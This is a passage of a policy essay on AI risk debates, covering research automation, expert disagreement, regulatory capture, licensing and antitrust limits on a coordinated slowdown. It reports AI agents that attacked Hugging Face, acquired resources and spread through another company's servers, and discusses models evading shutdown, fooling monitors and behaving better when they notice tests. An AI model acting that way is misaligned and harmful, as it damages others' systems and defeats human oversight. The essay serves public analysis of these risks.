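OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, makes that judgement look dated. The company estimates that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

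These are the company's own estimates, and they cover the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, probably the ones they expected to go well. AI can also do many of the tasks without making research much faster. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast, and in practice less than that, because people have to check the AI's half.

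In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability was rising at a steady rate. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Things may have changed in those weeks, or he may have been using the term loosely for any AI that helps build its successor. The measured trend seems like better evidence than a remark in an interview, though Kavukcuoglu can see the lab's data.

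AI now contributes more to AI research than "nowhere close" suggests, but those contributions haven't yet set off the predicted explosion.

Outside the laboratories, change looks as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. US Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December show about a quarter of American businesses using AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies saw some effect from AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

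These figures support the economic half of the normal-technology view, but they have little bearing on control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. No business had adopted it, so slow adoption couldn't have given anyone more time to deal with it.

### Why experts still disagree

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fall into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters also differ over how much AI safety matters, but 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

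Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, which is a large part of the doomers' argument. The least worried experts also tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this as a sign that explaining the basic concepts would help. That may be so, but people who are already worried about AI also have more reason to read about how it might go wrong. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether their worry is justified.

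A study by the Forecasting Research Institute makes it harder to blame the disagreement on unfamiliarity with the arguments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. After weeks of reading and discussing each other's arguments, neither group had moved much towards the other. The concerned group's final median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

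The organisers then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can independently copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, while the concerned would be reassured if it was no. But the participants expected even a top crux to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

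The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about the longer run and, more generally, about how far to trust a theoretical argument for something that has never happened. The two groups mostly agreed about what would happen in the next few years. They also gave surprisingly similar odds that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at some point in the next thousand years, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how soon things could go badly wrong and whether people would have time to react.

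The organisers chose the study's 22 participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show what experts in general think. It also took place in 2023, when the crux about avoiding shutdown was hypothetical. The agents of July 2026 acquired resources on their own and spread through another company's servers. Nobody has shown that they kept running after OpenAI tried to stop them, so the crux remains open, though it now looks much less far-fetched.

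### What would change people's minds

Doomers should worry less if models learned to stop when they couldn't finish a task within the rules, which OpenAI has begun to reward in training. To be convincing, the improvement would have to last through several generations of more capable models and appear where the models see no sign of a test. If bad behaviour fell while models remarked more often on being tested, as in AISI's replay, the fall would be weak evidence. It would also help if a monitor caught a new kind of attack by a model more capable than itself, without first being tuned on that attack.

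For Narayanan and Kapoor, the event to watch for is a serious break-out while every safeguard is running. The incidents of 2026 don't qualify, because the testers had switched off several safeguards. An agent that stayed hidden in a company's systems after its operators tried to remove it would be even worse. A clear acceleration in AI capabilities that extra computing power couldn't explain would also be worse, because it would suggest that AI's contributions to research were compounding.

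Critics who blame the companies could test their view by watching what happens once companies face real penalties. If serious incidents become rare after California wins or legislators require companies to report incidents, even as models improve, the critics will have been largely right. If public bodies and careful companies keep having the same incidents as careless companies, ownership will look like the smaller part of the problem.

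METR may soon provide some of this evidence. In September it agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases for at least eight weeks. Anthropic gave it access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. METR may therefore be able to find out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, a question OpenAI had excluded from the Hugging Face investigation.

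## Whether talk of extinction serves the companies and crowds out other harms

Most of what the public knows about the break-ins of 2026 comes from the companies whose models broke in. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX went further and asked for AI development to slow down, because they feared it could threaten humanity's existence. Companies don't usually warn people that their own products could kill everyone, and many critics suspect that these companies gain from doing so. The critics often merge four claims:

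1. Insincerity: executives who talk about extinction don't believe in it.
2. Advertising: a product that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying.
3. Capture: frightened governments will pass rules that large companies can live with and smaller ones can't.
4. Distraction: the warnings take attention away from harms that AI already does.

Each claim could be true without the others. An executive might really fear extinction, lose customers by admitting it, and still end up with a law that ruins smaller competitors.

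### Critics on the left and right

The journalist Natasha Lennard makes the distraction claim in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. She thinks it would waste time to guess whether the executives mean what they say or want to draw in more investment. Whatever they believe, she argues, warnings about extinction give them "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage that AI is known to be doing already, including through data centres and military AI. She is also suspicious of the timing, because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

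In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He is dismayed that journalists asked so little about where Coxon's beliefs came from and assumed that the people who build AI must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and have done it so well that they now seem to believe it themselves.

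David Sacks made the capture claim from the right in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. He accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Matt Stoller also thinks the companies use the panic to write their own rules, but he fears that big companies will get too little regulation. Both could be right about the same law, since a licensing requirement can shut out start-ups while imposing very little on the companies that get a licence.

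### Whether the executives mean it

Unlike Lennard and Ball, some commentators accuse the executives of lying. Scott Alexander, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, answers that accusation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

His best evidence is how early Dario Amodei was discussing the danger. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a 62-page debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. By 2017 he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, and he said on a podcast that he feared an "arms race" in which competing companies would neglect safety. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,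 kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

It is therefore hard to believe that Amodei invented the fear to sell Anthropic's products. But the same events show sincere alarm and commercial ambition inside one company, so there may be no single answer to whether OpenAI as a whole is sincere. The dates also weaken Ball's argument, because the industry can't have originated a story that is older than its leading companies. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He could still be right that the companies gave the story a much larger audience.

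Alexander also lists people who gave up money or a job before sounding the alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in his resignation thread, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, they understate their fears in public.

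*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist. A real slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. But the statement asked the US government only to support the development of tools for a slowdown, so they gave up little by signing. Their signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation would be.

#### What researchers outside the companies think

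Alexander argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those inside. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, both began warning the public in 2023, though Hinton had only just left Google. Alexander also cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned 1,580 AI researchers in 2024. All had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more, and about 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

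The question covers more than extinction, so someone who expects AI to take over peacefully and leave everybody alive should also give a high number. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, asked several versions in 2023 and says that some participants got one limited to the next 100 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for a version without a time limit, which asked what probability researchers put on future AI advances causing the same outcome. The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. The higher figures from 2024 may show that researchers have become more worried, but only if they answered the same version.

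The survey results may also be skewed by who replied. In 2023 AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports significant steps to minimise and measure bias, but bias could still matter a lot if worried people were keener to answer. In the extreme case, where nobody who ignored the email was worried, half of the respondents would be only 7.5% of the researchers contacted. Self-selection can have a strong effect, as it did among people who chose to attend a Harvard event on existential risk, whose average answer before the event was 50.5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing of the 2023 question.

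The survey shows that many researchers with no product to promote take the danger seriously. It doesn't show that outsiders are as worried as company employees, because it didn't compare the two groups. Together with the dates and the resignations, the survey makes the charge of insincerity very weak against Amodei and most of the others who have raised the alarm.

Critics would do better to question the belief that a careful company should build dangerous AI before a careless one does. Acting on that belief has made Amodei extremely rich. He feared superintelligence in 2013, but we can't infer from that whether he would have reached the same conclusion about building it if there had been no money in it.

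#### Why motives don't settle the question

Even if every executive were lying, AI could still be dangerous, just as houses still burn down although the people who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire. Sincere people can also be wrong, so Amodei's sincerity isn't evidence of whether a superintelligence would seek power. Anyone who ignores people with a financial interest will have to ignore some of the sceptics too, including LeCun, who says he isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company.

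Motive matters when we have to take somebody's word for something, such as what an unreleased model can do, but much less when other people can check. Hugging Face, for example, had no reason to advertise OpenAI's agents, and it locked them out before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

### Whether fear sells AI

The advertising claim has some logic. Alexander summarises it as the idea that an AI smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough for your business workflow. An investor who hears that a company may soon build the most powerful technology in history might well pay more attention to its power than to its danger.

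Investment did surge as the warnings spread. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite figures showing that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains both trends more simply, because it attracted investors and gave people a reason to worry. They also point out that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks of their products, which would be strange if frightening people were a reliable way to sell things.

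Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell in the days around the September warnings. This is weak evidence against the claim that the warnings work as advertising. A few days of trading can reflect many things, and Anthropic wasn't yet a public company. Investors may also have feared that governments would act on the warnings, even if they were very impressed by the technology.

The warnings have done little to make AI popular with the public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. This could do little harm to a company if its customers were mostly businesses that drew the opposite conclusion. An experiment could test this by showing investors or corporate buyers descriptions of the same product with and without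 a warning. Until someone finds that warnings attract these buyers, advertising is a possible side benefit of the warnings but a poor explanation of why people give them.

### How honest people can capture regulation

Even a sincere warning can help a company capture its regulators. The economist Bruce Yandle explained this pattern with a story about bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. In AI, the same person can believe in the danger and profit from the regulation meant to address it.

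A rule can hurt small companies without mentioning them. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in lawyers, tests and audits. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but a start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to close. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warned of this kind of effect in 2023, when they said that rules against misuse would probably protect large companies.

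Legislators can protect start-ups by exempting small companies, so Sacks's accusation looks weak in at least one important case. Anthropic had just backed SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a law might still inconvenience start-ups, for instance if large companies passed the paperwork on to them, but it would be a poor way to drive them out of the market.

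The newsletter Transformer has made almost the opposite complaint, that Amodei's proposals were too mild for his warnings. His January essay warned of five kinds of disaster but asked mainly for chip controls and transparency. A critic could reasonably see this as a subtler kind of capture, where a company gets credit for supporting regulation while making sure it isn't much of a burden. Amodei might answer that he asked for what he thought legislators would pass. He has since called for a slowdown, which is harder to dismiss as mild, although a slowdown that applied equally to all would also help today's leading companies stay ahead.

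Some proposals from inside the companies would clearly burden the companies themselves. In September, 22 researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and a Meta vice-president, wrote a joint paper warning that self-improving AI could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause extinction. According to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), they want companies to tell regulators how far they have automated their research. They also want regulators to station inspectors inside the companies, and they want a mechanism for cutting back or pausing development when a company fails to meet safety standards. These rules would mostly affect companies automating AI research on a large scale, which few start-ups are doing.

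Even if support for a law is sincere when it passes, companies could still capture its inspectors later. An inspector who spends years in a company's offices depends on its staff for information and may hope to work there one day. The scheme's designers would need to consider who pays the inspectors, how often they move and where they may work next.

As of late 2026, the companies hadn't got the federal slowdown they asked for, despite the warnings. Hendrix quotes President Trump rejecting the idea because "whoever wins AI, wins", and complaining about "negative forces". Many of the people who raise the alarm also work against the companies. The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and MIRI wants to ban the companies' most ambitious work. Regulatory capture is still the most serious claim about the companies'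 interests, because it could happen without a plot. Alexander calls the capture story "clearly false", and he is probably right that there is no secret plan to use fear against competitors. But his evidence about sincerity can't rule out that frightened governments will write rules with too much help from the companies they trust. Whether a particular rule favours large companies depends on its text and on who enforces it.

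### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Lennard's distraction claim also doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Swoboda and colleagues consider whether talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms by increasing investment in AI, letting executives dominate the policy debate, helping companies steer that debate towards the future, or leading politicians to focus their bills on the future. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anybody. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination might prioritise removing biased material from training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover might think it useless.

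Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk, and most of the evidence is from 2023 and 2024. But the step-by-step approach is useful, because attention isn't scarce for everyone in the same way. A survey respondent can worry about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but a newspaper has only one front page, a legislature has a limited number of days, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once.

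#### The public

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

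This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. It also can't show how legislators, funders or editors behave, who, unlike the participants, have to choose between topics.

A poll from September 2026, when extinction was widely covered in the news, is consistent with the experiments. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Nobody knows how people would have answered without the September warnings, but many were plainly still concerned about jobs after hearing them.

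#### Newsrooms and legislatures

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to classify the harms covered in English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The table gives each category's share of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm. An article could count towards several categories.

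| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental, such as energy and water use | 1.9% |

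Extinction didn't dominate the news in those years, even though they included the 2023 statement and the first big wave of warnings. Still, existential risks appeared in nearly four times as many articles as environmental ones, so campaigners against data centres had some reason to feel that journalists were ignoring them. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks more than left-leaning ones did (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risks less (0.7% against 2.4%). That could be a trade-off between the two topics, or it could just reflect what their readers care about.

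The counts have limits. GPT-4o agreed only moderately with human coders across the full set of categories, though Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories on which it did best. A front-page story counts the same as a brief mention on page 20. The data end almost two years before Coxon resigned, and the share for existential risks must have been far higher in September 2026, at least for a few weeks.

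Swoboda and colleagues' evidence about legislators comes mostly from California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. This shows that politicians were able to deal with current problems while people around them talked about extinction, but not whether they would have passed more laws on those problems if nobody had mentioned it. Lennard's examples raise the same difficulty. Opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing when the executives issued their warnings, so if the executives wanted to distract people from it, they hadn't succeeded yet.

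#### Researchers

Researchers who study extinction risks and those who study present harms usually belong to separate fields, AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations between co-authors stayed within one field. That figure seems to leave out authors whose papers had keywords from both fields, who made up 51% of authors with at least two papers. The two fields may therefore mix more than that figure indicates, although shared keywords are only weak evidence of this.

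Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between the two fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link safety to ethics. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that dependence probably arises because a few people in any large field have many co-authors.

AI safety and AI ethics papers rarely discuss each other's ideas. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model rate how far 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and checked a sample of the ratings themselves. They classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Many of these had no particular reason to engage, since a paper on a technical fault in a robot's training needn't discuss discrimination. Only 32 papers set out to discredit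 the other field, and ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers. Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative account of AI catastrophe, works for Google DeepMind, so some ethicists may not consider her neutral.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety and ethics researchers share many concerns, including systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The two fields overlap most directly on value alignment, where a safety researcher may ask how to train a model to follow human values and an ethicist may ask whose values those are.

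None of this shows that safety research takes anything away from ethics research. Two groups can ignore each other without competing, and Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics. Crowding out seems most plausible in funding, which paper counts measure poorly. To test for it, someone would need to find out what the funders of safety research would have funded instead. A donor who wants to prevent extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research, in which case people studying biased algorithms would have lost nothing.

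## Where the policies conflict and where they agree

A foundation that worries about both extinction and biased algorithms can fund work on both. Legislators face a harder choice because a law that reduces the risk of AI escaping human control may also give a few companies more power, while breaking up those companies may make AI harder to control.

The table shows how highly each camp ranks eight measures. The last column covers people such as Dario Amodei and Tom Davidson, who fear both misaligned AI and whoever ends up controlling obedient AI. No camp has published a ranking of all eight, so some entries are inferences from its other arguments.

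| Measure | Doomers | Governance-focused critics | Narayanan and Kapoor | People who fear both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or compute cap | Top priority, and worldwide | Split: some would accept strict limits, others think extinction is a fantasy | Against | Split: David Krueger wants a halt, Amodei a slower pace |
| Licensing | Low: a licensed superintelligence would still be lethal | Low if the companies help write the rules | Against | High, with safeguards against favouritism |
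| Limits on open-weight models | High: nobody can recall a published model | Split: open models may weaken the big companies, but perhaps not by much | Against | High for the most dangerous models |
| Antitrust | Low: more competitors may mean a faster race | Top priority | High, as a way to promote competition | Medium: several suppliers make a coup harder |
| Liability | Low: somebody has to survive to sue | Top priority | Medium: causes are hard to prove | Low against coups, whose winners would control the courts |
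| Outside audits | Medium: nobody can yet audit a model's goals | High if the auditors answer to the public | High | High |
| Whistleblower protection | High: a halt needs informants | High | High | High |
| Resilience spending | Low against a superintelligence | High where it strengthens public institutions | Top priority | High |

Only whistleblower protection ranks high with everyone, though outside audits come close.

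Some of the conflicts are milder than the table suggests. Antitrust, for example, needn't mean more companies racing each other. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that regulators might stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, and calls for closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships. A doomer could support stopping those investments, since that would cut off some of the money for larger training runs. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that rules set in advance will probably work better than lawsuits brought afterwards, and doomers also want rules that apply before the harm. The same paper says that open-source development may be only an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition. If so, critics of the big companies would lose less from limits on open-weight models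 than they might expect.

### The nonproliferation dilemma

Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If the company publishes the weights, hospitals and small agencies can use the model to protect themselves, and researchers anywhere can study it. Criminals can also strip out its safeguards, and if the model turns out to have dangerous aims of its own, nobody can switch off all the copies. If the company keeps the weights secret, people can still shut the model down, but the company decides who may use it and at what price.

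Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how protecting against either of two dangers may make the other worse. Protection against a superintelligence calls for central control over AI, which concentrates power. They worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, to undermine democracy or simply to squeeze more money out of others, and protection against those people often means making powerful AI more widely available.

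They doubt that a compromise would work. A government that licensed 20 companies instead of five, for instance, might have too many to watch closely and still too few to spread the benefits.

Their way out is to start with policies that help whoever is right. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, for example by funding research on AI's risks and hiring technical experts into government.
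3. Preparing for particular harms, through early warning systems, incident reports, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
4. Spreading AI and authority over it more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

Only the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue it cautiously for now and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That approach is sensible for adding regulators, because a legislature that has created three agencies can merge them into one. It works badly for releasing open models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. But a government that concentrates AI in a few hands may also find the decision hard to reverse, since the people who gain power from it will resist giving it up.

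Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation would fail to stop capable models from spreading, because the knowledge needed to train them is already widespread, the cost is small for a state, and criminals can ignore a licence requirement. They also say that relying on a handful of systems would create single points of failure. MIRI's draft agreement would control AI chips instead.

### A licence that few companies can get

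Suppose Congress required a licence, costing $20 million a year, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At first this would hardly affect competition, because anyone who could pay for the chips could also pay for the licence. A training run of that size would take 10,000 H100 chips almost eight months, and at 2025 prices the chips would cost over $300 million.

But training methods improve. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after four years about 125 chips, costing just under $4 million, could train an equally capable model in the same time. Regulators could leave the threshold unchanged and let anyone build such a model without a licence, or lower it to 10²⁴, which would make the licence cost five times as much as the chips. A rule that began as a small extra expense for the largest companies would then keep everyone else out, even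 if nobody intended it.

Amodei proposed something similar in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares advanced AI to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Models above a compute threshold would have to pass outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The proposal would license the release of models but not their training, so it would do less about accidents inside the laboratory.

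#### What each camp expects

A doomer would welcome having fewer sites to inspect but would still expect the licensed companies to build something lethal, because no existing test shows what goals a system has.

Critics of corporate power and opponents of regulation both expect the licensed companies to shape the tests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, a right-wing opinion piece, uses the analogy of makers of new drugs designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs could never reach the market. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

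Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that the rule shuts out researchers and small companies, and that attackers wouldn't apply for permission. Someone who fears a coup would point out that it gives a few companies the most powerful systems and lets the government punish any of those companies that displeases it.

As Fortune (2026) reports, Amodei replied to his critics that whether regulation protects the public or the incumbents is "complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of." He is right about that, and some of the objections do have remedies:

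- A public licensing body, with its own laboratories and well-paid staff, would be harder for the companies to steer than private testers who depend on them for business. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Critics such as Stoller have reason to insist on the agency, though they would also want courts to be able to overrule it.
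- If Congress gave licence holders no exemption from antitrust law, they couldn't use their meetings about safety to fix prices or keep out rivals. This answers the fear of a cartel. It does nothing to slow the race, and it may make a slowdown harder to agree on.
- Equal limits on governments would require the army and the intelligence agencies to meet the same conditions. This addresses the fear of a coup, and doomers want it too, since a misaligned system would be no safer in a military laboratory. Secrecy makes it the hardest condition to enforce.
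- A fee in proportion to the cost of the training run would keep the licence affordable as chips and methods improve, although the public would then have to pay for most of the tests on small developers.

A licence with all four would satisfy many critics who worry about corporate power. But doomers would still lack a test for dangerous goals, and Narayanan and Kapoor would still object that the state was restricting people because of a danger it couldn't demonstrate.

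### Slowing down together

By September Amodei had decided that testing was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

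Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He wants companies to take long enough over each model to align and safeguard it, and outsiders to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
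3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same.

The second step is much harder for a company to take alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. They can escape if they make a binding agreement and each can check that the other keeps it.

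#### Why the agreement may be illegal

Antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements like this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to produce less. If all the bakeries in a town agreed to bake half as much bread, a court would condemn the agreement without considering whether eating less bread would improve customers' health.

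Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a joint pause might count as the same offence. A company that pauses alone under public pressure takes little legal risk but achieves little. An effective pause needs commitments, notices to the other companies, inspections and penalties for companies that break the pause, and these would prove an illegal agreement in court. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with a common auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

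Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. When an association of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about an agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

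Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, citing the companies' public statements as evidence that they agreed to slow down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The alleged victims are people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public support for a slowdown is weak proof of a secret deal, so the suit may well fail, but it shows why a cautious lawyer would tell executives to say less.

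#### Whether to grant a waiver

Amodei asked the US government to mediate the companies' talks or at least permit them, for example by issuing antitrust waivers. Many people suspected a trick. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, says he is "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name." Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

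Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he says but still objects to his plan. He argues that every part of it benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that Anthropic would revise the plan if it hindered the company. His doubt has some precedent. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that Anthropic at first opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024. Amodei later wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain.

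OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, told Bloomberg that he didn't expect to need an antitrust waiver, noting that airlines are already allowed to share sensitive safety information. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room than the debate suggests. They are probably right that companies can warn each other of dangerous behaviour without a waiver. But airlines that share safety information don't agree to fly fewer planes, so their example supports the easy part of Amodei's plan, sharing warnings, but not the limit on progress.

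Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, so the poll can't show what the profession as a whole thinks.

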